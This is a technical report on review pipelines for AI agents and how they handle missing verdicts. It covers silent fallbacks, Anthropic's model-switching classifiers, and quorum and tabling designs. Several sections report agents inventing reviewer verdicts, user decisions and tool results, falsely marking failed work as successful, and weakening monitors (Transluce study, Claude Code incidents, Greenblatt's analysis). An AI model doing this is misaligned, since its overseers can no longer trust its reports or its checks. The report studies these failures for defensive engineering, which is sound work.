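*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which measures how random models' outputs are, retries up to five times when an answer is malformed, empty, a refusal or outside the allowed range. It reports retry rates from 0.0% of calls for GPT-5.4 to 68.6% for Llama-3.2-1B on its real-world tasks. It argues that the retries do not bias its measurements, which are meant to describe only valid outputs. That argument does not apply to reviewing, where a refusal or an unreadable objection may be the most informative thing the reviewer produced.

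Some evidence suggests that unusable verdicts are not random. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none when given identical prompts. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a judge answered at all. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes judges that scored the answers of an AI dental hygiene coach. One judge failed to produce 54 of 8,400 scores, and 25 of those were for the same criterion, instruction following. The researchers had set the judges' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and rerunning the missing items on the local models produced the same gaps. When the same gaps recur, retries only use up time and money, and a harness that requires a verdict has to get it from another source.

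Unreadable answers are sometimes too rare to matter. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found only a small fraction in its judges' output and excluded them from its comparisons. A team can check its own pipeline by keeping every discarded answer and reading a sample. If most are rejections, the retry rule is making the panel more lenient.

### Three developers' accounts

Three developers have described failures of this type in their own systems. Each account is one person's version of events, written after the repair, and none includes the logs an outsider would need to check it.

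*Defensive Multi‑Agent Scoring* (Romitelli, 2026) describes the system closest to a review panel. Several agents score a blog post from 0 to 100, and a program combines their scores into a weighted average that decides whether the post passes. One agent had effectively returned nothing, but the program computed the average as if that agent had given an opinion. Romitelli does not say what number the program used for the missing score. How the program handles a missing score can decide whether the post passes. For example, if three agents have equal weight and two give 90 and 60, the average is 75 if the program leaves out the third agent and 50 if it counts the missing score as zero.

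Romitelli now records a failed agent as a review with a score of 0 and a confidence of 0. The first version of the fix invalidated the whole run if it contained any such record, which made the system too fragile. In the intended design, the failed review stays in the record but does not enter the average, and the run fails only if no real reviews remain. If a program leaves out the failed review but does not divide by the sum of the remaining weights, the total is the same as if the missing agent had given zero. Romitelli found that the system's weights added up to 1.1, with no sign of whether the code corrected for it. A separate "failed" field would also be safer than a pair of zeros, which a real reviewer could in principle return.

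*The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* describes a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts decide which alerts need action. A model on a local computer did the analysts' job, and its verdicts were posted to a team chat room. When that computer failed, the harness switched to a backup model on another machine, whose replies carried a success code but contained empty verdicts. The harness posted only verdicts that contained a finding, so it posted nothing for most of an hour. The logs showed no errors, and the developer learned of the problem when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day.

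The code in the post doesn't fully explain this. It defines a verdict with four required fields, and the Python library it appears to use would normally raise an error if they were missing, so the published version is probably simplified. The repair is sound either way. The program now raises an error when the finding or the reasoning is missing, and the switching code can treat an empty verdict as a failure. A test alert also runs through the system at regular intervals to confirm that it produces a card.

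*When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (Gorelik, 2026) describes how repair code caused a failure in a system that scores research items for academics who want to promote their work. A model reached its output limit partway through a nested answer, which had an entry for each item and several fields inside each entry. A repair function collected whatever labels and values it could find into one flat list. The next function found no item identifiers in the list and gave every item a score of zero. The user received an empty report, just as they would in a week with no good matches.

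Two other parts of the system failed in the same way over the next three days. Gorelik recommends that a repair function return either the complete part of an answer or nothing, and that the next function check for the expected identifiers before filling in zeros. In a review pipeline, the same repair could keep a file name and a line number from a truncated rejection but lose the decision, which a default value would then fill in.

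### When the provider changes the model

A provider can also switch models, so that a harness receives a review from a model it didn't request. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safety classifiers that screen requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

A fallback can assign two review slots to the same model. Suppose a panel consists of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and a model from another company, and the Fable 5 reviewer has to look for ways to hijack a session after the change to the login code. If a classifier flags that request and it falls back to Opus 4.8, the pipeline still receives three reviews, but they come from only two models.

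Opus 4.8 reads the change again for its second review, so that review is not a copy of the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports how strongly errors correlate between judges that differ only in their training seed. If the errors in the two Opus 4.8 reviews correlate that strongly and the third reviewer is independent, a bad change in the worked example passes with probability 0.14, compared with 0.104 for a fully independent panel and 0.2 for a panel with a copied verdict. The errors of two runs of exactly the same model are probably more strongly correlated than that. Opus 4.8 may also miss more than Fable 5 would have.

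Anthropic's rules direct flagged requests to the same few models. The documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, noted that Opus 4.8 was then the only fallback permitted for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps now send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A panel of Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.8 could therefore become three runs of Opus 4.8. This should be rare in ordinary code review, because Opus 5.5 still accepts requests to scan source code for vulnerabilities. But the classifiers check everything a model reads, including files, so a sample attack in a test file might trigger them.

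Anthropic has disclosed these switches since the launch. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, states that the web, desktop and mobile apps show the user which model answered. In the main programming interface, the API, a flagged request produces a refusal unless the developer has turned on fallback, in which case the response records the switch.

The exception was a restriction on requests about building frontier language models. The same Claude model still answered, but with limited effectiveness, and the user was not told. Willison (2026) pointed this out on June 10 in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). In a review pipeline, this would have been harder to detect than a change of model, because the record would still have shown the right model name. Anthropic apologized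 and dropped the hidden restriction within two days of the launch, according to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Since then, these requests have also visibly gone to an Opus model.

The apps still announce each switch with a notice and a label on the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Users can also turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. For the API, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* said in June that developers should name a fallback model. The current version also offers a "default" setting, under which Anthropic chooses the fallback according to the type of request. It does not list the choices for each model in the API, so a developer who uses this setting may not know which model was substituted until the answer arrives.

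The response then identifies the model in up to three places:

- The model field names the model that produced the answer.
- A fallback block marks the point where one model handed over to another.
- A usage list records each attempt.

Checking only for a fallback block can miss answers from the fallback model. After one switch, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those answers have no fallback block, because no model declined the requests. A developer who runs reviewers as subagents also has to configure fallback for each one, since the setting doesn't carry over to calls made from inside a tool.

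Whether the substitution is silent therefore depends mostly on the harness. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, and that evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it completed alone and 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over, though the two groups contained different tasks. An orchestrator that receives only the text of a review and takes the reviewer's name from its own settings would attribute both models' work to Fable 5.

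Third-party gateways, which pass requests on to many providers, may not report when they switch models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches on such services, and proposes a way to detect them from the returned text.

### The engineering case against fallback

In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon Web Services argues that fallback code is usually a mistake even in ordinary software. He distinguishes three ways to handle a failure: a retry repeats the same operation, failover repeats it on another copy of the same service, and fallback uses a different mechanism to get the result. In these terms, switching from a failed reviewer to a different model is a fallback, even though programmers often call it failover.

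Gabrielson's main example is an outage at Amazon around 2001. The website showed delivery times for each product, and its servers cached them because the database could not handle all the requests. If a cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses around the world, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

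According to the article, a fallback is hard to test because the conditions that trigger it are hard to reproduce. Since it rarely runs, its bugs can stay hidden for months or years. It is also usually worse than the main method in some way, or the system would use it all the time. Amazon prefers to make the main method more reliable, or to return an error for the calling program to handle. If a fallback is unavoidable, the article recommends running it continuously alongside the main method.

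Much of this applies to a backup reviewer. A model that reviews changes only when another model fails will have a short record, so nobody will know its miss rate when it is needed. The team could have it review a random sample of changes every week and compare its verdicts with those of the regular reviewers. The backup could also be overloaded if the main reviewer fails for everyone at once and every pipeline turns to the same backup. An overload attracts attention, but a backup reviewer that approves too much can go unnoticed because it doesn't cause an outage.

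*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides systematic evidence that error-handling code is a weak point. The study examined 198 randomly chosen failures from the public bug reports of five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost normal access. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly detected and signalled a non-fatal error, but other code then handled it wrongly. In 25%, that code ignored the error or only logged it. For example, one database removed the entry for an old section of a table before creating the replacements. When the operation failed, the program logged "split failed" and carried on, and the data was lost.

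These figures do not show how often error handling fails, because errors that software handled correctly produced no bug reports. The definition of "catastrophic" also leaves out most quiet failures. Of the 44 failures in the sample that produced an incorrect result, only one counted as catastrophic. A silently substituted review would also be an incorrect result, so the study is better evidence of where such bugs arise than of how much harm they do.

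The study does not support stopping at every error either. In 8% of the catastrophic failures, a program shut down an entire cluster of machines because of an error it could have survived. Romitelli made the same mistake on a smaller scale with an overly strict first fix.

The problem may be getting worse as AI writes more of the code. *AIRA* (2026), which proposes a method for inspecting AI-generated programs, argues that these programs tend to suppress errors and return optimistic values because a program that keeps running looks more successful than one that stops. If so, an agent that writes its own harness is likely to write something like the last line of the first example above.

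### A degraded page and a degraded check

The opposing view is that a partial service, which engineers call graceful degradation, is usually better than none. DoorDash, the delivery company, recommends fallbacks for its translation systems because retries cannot help when the connection between two services is down. If a translation fails, for instance, an app could show the original text, and many customers could still order. *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud* also concludes that production agents need fallbacks, because providers will have outages and models will return malformed answers.

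Review pipelines also need to tolerate some failures. If each of three reviewers independently fails on 2% of changes, a pipeline that stops for every missing review will hold up about 6% of its changes. Developers who wait that often may switch the check off, which would be worse than occasionally deciding based on two reviews.

When a shopping page loses its delivery times, the customer can see that they are missing and can still use the rest of the page. But a check's only output is information about the change, and that information is useful only because the verdict could have been different. A default approval is the same for good and bad changes, so it gives no information about either. It also looks exactly like a real approval, so the person relying on it doesn't know to allow for the missing review.

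The harm from a degraded page also appears quickly, in complaints or lost orders, and the company can weigh it against the harm from an outage. A bad change that passes a degraded check may cause trouble weeks later, and by then the record will show that three reviewers approved it.

*The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud* suggests that every fallback should record an event when it runs and have a stated limit on what it may hide. A retry may cover a brief rate limit, for example, but not a persistent shortage of capacity. For a missing review, a reasonable limit is that the harness may hide a delay but must report any review that never arrives. It can retry silently, as long as the retries don't depend on the verdict. If they fail, the summary can show the gap, as in "two of three reviewers responded, and both approved".

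## When the orchestrating model writes the missing review itself

When the orchestrator is a language model, it can write a new review for each missing one, with a confidence score and reasons that refer to the actual change. Such a review may look more like careful work than a default value does. Fallback code fills every gap the same way, so a programmer can find the line responsible, but no line of the program contains a review the orchestrator writes.

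### From an empty slot to a finished review

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text based on everything in its context. An orchestrator's context holds its instructions, its own earlier messages and the results that the harness inserts after each tool call.

Suppose in the login example the first and third reviewers have accepted the change, using the four labelled fields of a MARS review, and the second reviewer's result is blank. The orchestrator has to pass three reviews to the meta-reviewer. Its context contains two completed reviews and an empty slot for another, so a third review in the same style is a likely continuation. The model can easily make it specific because the diff is in its context too. The model could also write "The second reviewer returned nothing." Which one it writes depends on its training and on how clearly the blank result indicates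 a failure.

The harness marks where each tool result begins and ends, but the orchestrator's summary of the reviews is its own message, whether it copied the reviews or made them up. If it makes up "Reviewer 2: accept, confidence 4", nothing in that line distinguishes it from the lines for the real reviews. The orchestrator could find the mistake only by going back to the blank tool result. A meta-reviewer that receives only the three forms could not find it.

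Sometimes the harness puts a false statement into the context. In the Cursor forum thread *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, staff confirmed a bug in the tool that lets an agent question the user. If the connection dropped while the agent was waiting, the question ended with an empty result, and the software turned that result into a message saying the user had skipped the question. An agent that then relied on its own judgment would have been acting reasonably on false information.

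### Invented results in 8,600 coding sessions

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a study of how often coding agents mislead their users in ordinary work. The researchers examined 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset, SWE-chat, and from their own use of coding agents. They looked for two behaviours:

- Overselling means giving the user a better picture of the work than the transcript supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them.
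- Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. It includes writing a verdict that should have come from a reviewer.

Claude Opus 5 used a written rubric to judge whether each transcript showed the behaviour, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case could be severe because of its consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production, or because of flagrant conduct, such as inventing records of checks that never happened. The team also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe finding and used the disagreements to improve the rubric.

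The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The overselling cases included agents that reported a review as passed before it had finished and agents that invented a person's approval. Both figures cover many other kinds of conduct, so neither is a rate of silent substitution. Many sessions had no review step to evade, so the rate of severe evasion among sessions with one must be higher than 1.9%.

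One of the severe overselling cases involved a person's missing answers. A user had started a planning workflow in which an agent interviews the user and records the answers in a file, and other agents treat those answers as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen calls returned "User has answered your questions:" with no answer after it. Each time, the agent named a specific choice in its reasoning, such as "Keep both versions" or "Existing footer", and repeated it back as the user's decision.

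The agent then committed the file and listed about a dozen product decisions under the title "Decisions Captured". The user was confused and asked where the answers had come from, since nobody had asked any questions. The agent replied that it had been "making up all the decisions myself". The file was on a feature branch and the user objected quickly, so little harm followed. Transluce still rated the case as severe, because the agent had received an empty answer and had no basis for sixteen specific choices.

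The other case came from a set-up that produced many of the severe evasion cases. Its instructions told the orchestrator to coordinate the work and not to implement anything. The orchestrator noticed that a subagent had failed, made the changes itself and marked the work as a success. It knew about the failure when it recorded the success, so it had not misread a blank result. Anyone who read only the status would have concluded that the subagent had done its job. If the subagent had been a reviewer, this would have met all three conditions for silent substitution.

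Agents in some other sessions wrote entries in execution logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit, so a log the orchestrator can write to is poor evidence that a reviewer ran.

One user accounted for almost half of the study's severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1%, or somewhat more if that user also supplied many of the sessions. Each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks, so the results cannot show which model misleads its users most.

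Omissions were also hard to judge. An agent may call a change ready to merge without ever having started the required reviewers, and the judge has to read the whole transcript to confirm that they never ran. The study probably undercounts such cases, which are among the most relevant to missing reviews.

### Cancelled calls in Claude Code

Claude Code can run several tool calls at once. Until June 2026, if one shell command in a batch failed, the harness cancelled the others, and their results came back empty or with a cancellation notice. Soon after Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, users reported that the model sometimes invented the missing results.

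yurukusa (2026), in *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, collected several of these reports from the project's public issue tracker. According to one of them, the model made up both the output of a tool and an instruction from the user after a partly cancelled batch. In another, it began to describe results before the parallel tasks had finished. Some users said that the problem became rare or disappeared when they went back to Opus 4.7. By June 3, these two reports had 15 and 11 reactions from other users, which gives little idea of how common the problem was. The collection is also second-hand, and its author sells a handbook about this kind of failure.

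On June 2, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a failed shell command no longer cancels the rest of its batch (Ishikawa, 2026, *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161*). This removed one common source of empty results, but it did not change what the model writes when a result is empty for another reason, such as a lost connection.

Since November 4, a subagent stops when a safety classifier flags its request and the user has chosen to approve each change of model. In a review pipeline, this results in a missing review. On November 6, Anthropic changed the message that Claude receives after safeguards stop a subagent. The message now instructs Claude to try again with a narrower prompt or inform the user, "instead of doing the work itself". A model that follows this instruction will not make the kind of substitution that Transluce found.

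The developer therealjhuber gives a detailed first-hand account in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*. In their pipeline, Claude Code wrote changes, OpenAI's Codex audited them, and the software merged changes that passed. In the early hours of May 30, Claude sent the command to merge a change in the same batch as the command to read the audit's verdict. The verdict was "blocked", but the merge had already gone through. The audit was complete, but Claude did not have the verdict when it decided to merge, so this counts as a missing review.

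Over the next half hour, Claude invented three events. It twice described an attack in which text hidden in a file was meant to make it change a setting. The first time, it withdrew the claim before publishing it. The second time, it asked the developer how to respond, and admitted that the attack was imaginary only when the developer asked if it was real. The developer then requested a handover document with no hallucinations. In that document, Claude wrote that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers, when the command had returned an empty list. Claude noticed the error when it read the document back.

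Claude supplied much of this account, including the quotations from its own transcript. The developer had switched from Opus 4.7 two days earlier, but the session had also become very long, and some tool output that night really was unreliable. The new model is therefore only one of several possible causes. The developer points out that using a second model to catch the first model's bugs doesn't help if the first model invents the second one's verdict.

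Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but it still matters for review pipelines as a fallback for newer ones.

### When a summary turns a fragment into a result

An orchestrator can also lose the evidence that a result was incomplete. When a long conversation fills the context window, the harness replaces much of it with a summary, a step called compaction. The model then continues from the summary and treats it as accurate.

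*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), a paper by Tamba, documents how this went wrong in Claude Code. Vaughan's (2026) article about the paper, which has the same title, gives the sequence of events. A long-running script printed partial output to the screen, but the system stopped it with exit code 143 before it had saved any results. The summary nevertheless recorded the printed lines as confirmed outcomes, and later sessions relied on them without checking, even after a change of model version. According to the paper, the error was treating printed text as equivalent to results saved to disk.

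The output in these cases was genuine, but its status was wrong. A review could fail in the same way. Suppose a reviewer assigned two files prints "no problems" for one and is then killed. If the summary lists the reviewer as having found no problems, it presents a partial review as a complete one. The exit code that would have revealed the failure is no longer in the orchestrator's context.

A summary can also contain invented content. *Slipstream* (2026), which proposes a way to check summaries, describes a search agent that had confirmed one name. The summary replaced that name with a made-up one, and the agent then searched for the wrong thing. In another example, an agent had finished editing one file and had to leave a second one alone, but the summary included an instruction to remove a function everywhere.

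*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that after compaction an agent has to work out again which of its claims it had established. An orchestrator may start three reviewers, go through compaction and then apply the decision rule. If the summary lists three verdicts, the model has no reason to doubt any of them, and its report can be false even if it repeats the summary exactly.

### Two reviews that nobody heard

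rulestack, in *Your subagent finished*, a post from August 2026, describes a team that openly replaced its reviewers and still suffered for it. The team started two reviewing agents in Claude Code and received nothing from them. It declared them unresponsive, had the main agent review its own work, and published. Hours later, when the main agent finished its turn, both verdicts arrived at once.

The two reviews went missing for different reasons. One reviewer wrote its verdict as ordinary text, which went into its own transcript and not to the main agent. It did this round after round, and once noted that an earlier message might not have arrived. The other reviewer used the messaging tool correctly and received confirmation that its message had been sent. But the harness delivers such messages only when the main agent's turn ends, and that turn lasted hours. The team first called this a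 delivery bug, then corrected its account after learning that the tool was working as designed.

Both verdicts had been in files on the team's computer all along, and recovering them took five minutes. They contained two findings that the self-review had missed. One was a factual error that the team had already published and then had to correct.

This self-review was disclosed to the people who made the decision, so it was not a silent substitution. Disclosure did not make the review any better, because the main agent was still judging its own work. Calling the reviewers "unresponsive" also presented a guess as a fact, since the team knew only that no message had come. This made the fallback look necessary, although the team could have opened the transcripts. The error was already public by the time the real verdicts arrived.

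If self-review fills one of the three slots in the worked example, the author is judging a mistake it has already accepted once. If it accepts the mistake again 90% of the time, the panel passes about 33% of bad changes, compared with 10.4% with three independent reviewers. Rulestack's position was worse because self-review replaced both of its reviewers, leaving no outside judgment.

The team now tells each reviewer to write its verdict to a named file, which the main agent can read at any time. The main agent checks a reviewer's transcript before declaring that reviewer silent. When it needs an answer within the same turn, it uses an ordinary subagent call, which returns the verdict as its result.

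### Why a model fills the gap

Ryan Greenblatt offers a broad explanation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that an agent acts to look successful, sometimes at the expense of being successful. Greenblatt suggests that training causes this, because graders who cannot easily check a task reward answers that look complete, including some that skip the hard parts or leave out failures. The model learns a collection of habits that earned rewards, and Greenblatt does not think it has a coherent plan to deceive anyone.

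The evidence is mostly Greenblatt's experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, which Greenblatt says are not typical of how people use these models. The agents often left out parts of a task and then reported that they had finished. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually said at once that they had not. This suggests the model had the information available when it wrote the misleading report, though Greenblatt is unsure how much the model was using it.

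Reviewers helped, but agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a milder review. Misleading write-ups also persuaded some reviewers that the work was complete. An orchestrator with these habits might therefore weaken a review even when it replaces a failed reviewer with a real one.

A simpler explanation is that the model is confused about the state of its tools. A blank result after "User has answered your questions:" is ambiguous, as is an empty result from a cancelled call. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents stated wrong answers as fact much more often after receiving truncated data than after being explicitly refused access. This is consistent with unclear failures causing much of the problem. But confusion can't explain the orchestrator that noticed its subagent's failure and then reported a success.

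Training may also contribute to the confusion. *Better Models Worse Tools* notes that Claude Code's software repairs or retries many malformed tool calls, and suggests that models trained in such an environment learn which mistakes it tolerates. If training environments also tolerate missing results, a model may have had little reason to learn to stop when a result is missing.

Pressure to finish could also contribute. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, and that agents gave time limits as an excuse when none existed. A model might learn to stop early if training penalised long answers or cut them off. It might then invent a missing review because that ends the task sooner than restarting the reviewer, whether or not the result looks better.

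Users' reports are weak evidence for choosing among these explanations, because a change in the harness can look like a change in the model. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three faults in the product. One was a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers. The model was unaffected when used through the API.

### Answers from memory

If agents make up results mainly because a tool has failed, they should do so less often when nothing fails. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without tool failures in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The team placed a program between agents and their tools that could return errors or corrupt, delay or drop results. They drew the mix of faults from 57,240 discussion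 threads in public MCP projects.

Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, worked on 25 tasks in three harnesses. Each combination of model, task and harness ran three times under each of three conditions, for 450 runs per condition: with faults, with the program in place but passing everything through, and without the program. A judge model scored each answer, and faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

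The team also counted runs in which the judge rated the answer reasonably good but found almost no proper tool use. In one, the larger model converted a list of units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its choice of tools.

| Condition | Plausible answers without tool evidence, out of 450 runs |
|---|---|
| No program between agent and tools | 16 |
| Program in place, no faults | 21 |
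| Program in place, with faults | 27 |

Faults were not the main cause. In two of the three harnesses, the count was the same with faults as when the program only passed results through. In the third, OpenAI's Agents SDK, it rose from 3 to 9, which could be chance (*p* = 0.07). In 17 of the 27 runs counted in the fault condition, the agent had not called a tool, so no fault could have occurred. At most 10 of the 450 runs, or about 2%, could have been responses to a failed tool.

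An orchestrator might likewise write a review without starting the reviewer. A pipeline that looks only for errors would miss this, because a reviewer that never started produces no error. The pipeline also has to check that a run exists for each reviewer.

The study provides less evidence about ambiguous failures. About 71% of the faults in the chosen mix were explicit error messages, which are the easiest to recognise, and none truncated a result. The two models are also much weaker than current ones, and the agents worked alone. Still, the larger model maintained its performance no better than the smaller one when tools failed, so greater capability does not automatically fix the problem.

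The harness affected what agents did after a failure. In one harness, the model usually made a new plan using a different tool. In the other two, it more often stopped calling tools, probably because those harnesses treat any plain-text message from the model as the end of the task. If the model writes a made-up review as plain text in such a harness, the task can end before the model tries again to get the real one.

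### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The rates that Transluce measured cannot settle the matter, because the rubric counts misleading reports whatever their cause. An experiment could give an orchestrator a panel in which one reviewer always fails, and then vary one condition at a time. The explanations predict different changes in how often the orchestrator invents the missing review:

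| Change to the set-up | Confusion over tool state | Apparent-success-seeking | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blank result becomes "reviewer crashed, no verdict" | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| A program will compare the report with the log, and the agent knows this | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| The agent has ample time and context left | Little change | Little change | Large fall |

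The content of the invented reviews would also help show why the model wrote them. Suppose the change has an obvious bug, and one real reviewer has approved it while the other has rejected it. If the model is confused and writes the most plausible review, it should mostly reject the change. It should approve the change if the invented review is meant to make the task look successful, or to finish the task quickly when a rejection would mean more work.

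Researchers could also read the model's reasoning from when it fills the gap. In the sixteen-questions case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen an option, which fits confusion better than concealment. Reasoning such as "no response, so I will assume it approves" would fit concealment better. This evidence is imperfect because a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer.

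Each test has a weakness. A warning that a program will check the report may make a model more careful in general, even if it was only confused. A model may also behave better if it recognises the set-up as a test. Transluce avoided this problem by using real sessions. Researchers could check similar data to see whether inventions are more common after quiet failures than after explicit ones.

### Whether newer models do it less

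Anthropic claimed some progress on honesty when it launched Opus 4.8. According to Morelli's *Claude Opus 4.8 flags the bugs it writes four times more often*, the company said the model let flaws in its own code pass a quarter as often as Opus 4.7 did. Yet within days, users were reporting that the same model had invented tool results. A model can apparently become better at pointing out bugs in its own code while still making up results it never received.

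Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance that, for tasks like Greenblatt's own, the problems described in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about whether the work is good.

By that reasoning, invented reviews should be easier to eliminate than poor ones, because a program can check whether a reviewer returned a review, while judging whether the review is right can take an expert. Developers could therefore penalise invented reviews reliably during training, provided the grader uses the harness's record and not the orchestrator's summary.

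## Tabling: waiting for the missing review

The most cautious way to handle a missing review is to table the change, which means the pipeline makes no decision until the review arrives or someone with authority rules on the case. In the login example, the change stays unmerged, and the pipeline keeps the two verdicts it received and records that the second reviewer has not responded.

This report uses "tabling" in the American sense of setting a motion aside. In Britain, it means putting a motion forward for discussion. The US Congress also tables proposals in order to kill them, but here a tabled change has to come back for a decision.

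### Retries, rejections and hangs

A retry sends the request to the reviewer again. Tabling keeps the change on hold during the retries and after the last one fails. A rejection means the reviewer found the change bad and the author should fix it, whereas a tabled change may be good. If the pipeline records both as "not approved", the author may start rewriting code that works.

A hang is a wait with no deadline and nobody responsible for ending it. Teams can create one by accident. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, if a filter skips a whole workflow (a set of automated jobs), its checks stay "Pending" and block the merge. No result will ever arrive, because no job started. But if a condition skips a single job, that job reports "Success" without running, and the merge can go ahead. CircleCI, which runs automated tests, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes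 too. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it dropped the plan so that changes couldn't bypass required checks.

A check fails open if it lets work through when it is broken, and fails closed if it holds the work back. On GitHub, a skipped job fails open and a skipped workflow fails closed. Tabling also fails closed, but it includes a way to end the wait.

### When too few servers answer

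Some distributed databases also stop and wait when too many of their servers are missing. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a protocol that keeps identical copies of a log, an ordered list of changes to the data, on several servers. One server, the leader, sends each new entry to the others, and the entry becomes final once a majority of all the servers have stored it. That majority is the quorum, the smallest number of participants that must respond for a decision to be valid.

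Suppose a cluster has five servers, so the quorum is three. If two servers crash, the leader and the other two can still store new entries and make them final. The leader keeps resending the entries to the crashed servers until they return and catch up. If a third server crashes, the remaining two cannot make anything final. They don't lower the quorum to two or count a crashed server as having agreed. The database accepts no more changes until a third server is back.

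The rule works because any two groups of three servers out of five have at least one server in common. Every new majority therefore includes a server that holds the latest final entry. Rutgers' *Raft distributed consensus*, a set of course notes, describes what could happen without the rule. Three of five servers crash and the other two keep running. Then those two crash and two of the first three return. The returning servers lack the changes made while they were down and cannot get them.

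When a cluster has lost its quorum, its operators may want to switch off the check to get it running again. The *FAQ* for etcd, a widely used database built on Raft, warns that this can leave the servers with inconsistent data and make the problem worse. A team that lowers the number of required approvals during an outage is also weakening a safeguard to keep work moving.

The database gives up availability to keep consistency when it stops. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, define availability as every request eventually getting a response, and consistency as every response being correct. They explain why no system can guarantee both if its network can lose messages. A server that has lost contact with the others may have missed a newer value they accepted, so it must either answer and risk being wrong or keep waiting. Google's Chubby service, which uses an older majority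 protocol called Paxos, becomes unavailable if the network splits its servers.

Raft's guarantee also doesn't depend on timing. Slow messages can make the database unavailable, but they cannot make its log inconsistent. Tabling has a similar advantage over failing open. If a team sets its time limit too short, a pipeline that fails open will merge some changes without the missing review, while one that tables will only bother someone too early.

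### Why reviewers are not replicas

The servers in a Raft cluster are meant to hold the same data, so if two of five disappear, the other three still have every committed entry between them. But reviewers are meant to judge separately. If only one reviewer notices that old sessions survive a password reset and then crashes, that finding may be lost, however many other reviewers respond.

Raft also assumes that a server either works correctly or stops. But a reviewer can fail by returning an empty answer that looks like an approval, and an orchestrator can make up a verdict. So a quorum rule protects a review pipeline only if the harness counts only real verdicts.

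Raft also carries on when a minority of servers is missing, which is closer to abstention than to tabling. A pipeline that tables a change whenever any of its three reviews is missing is stricter, because its quorum is all three reviews.

The tabling rule can often be less strict without changing any decision. If a change needs two approvals out of three, the missing verdict matters only when the two available ones disagree. With the error rates in the worked example, two reviewers disagree on 18% of good changes and 32% of bad ones. Tabling only those cases would spare most good changes the wait, although the team would lose any comments from the third reviewer on the rest.

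### Ethics boards and their quorum

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) decide whether research on people may go ahead. The federal rule, 45 CFR 46.108, appears in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Except under a faster procedure for low-risk research, a board must review each study at a meeting where a majority of its members are present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. Without this quorum, the board can't decide on the study. Approval takes a majority of those present. On a board of twelve, at least seven members have to attend, and if only seven do, four can approve a study.

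OHRP's *January 11, 2024* (2024), a letter from the department's Office for Human Research Protections to Stockton University, concerns a board of that size. The university had made sure that at least six members were present, one fewer than a majority. It had not tracked attendance during meetings, and some meetings had gone ahead without a nonscientist. The office asked for a plan to identify and re-review the affected studies that were still active and supported by the department. In an earlier case, described in HHS's *Inadequate IRB Records*, the regulator found that actions taken without a required quorum "were not valid". A software team that discovers a substituted review could likewise send the changes that relied on it back for review.

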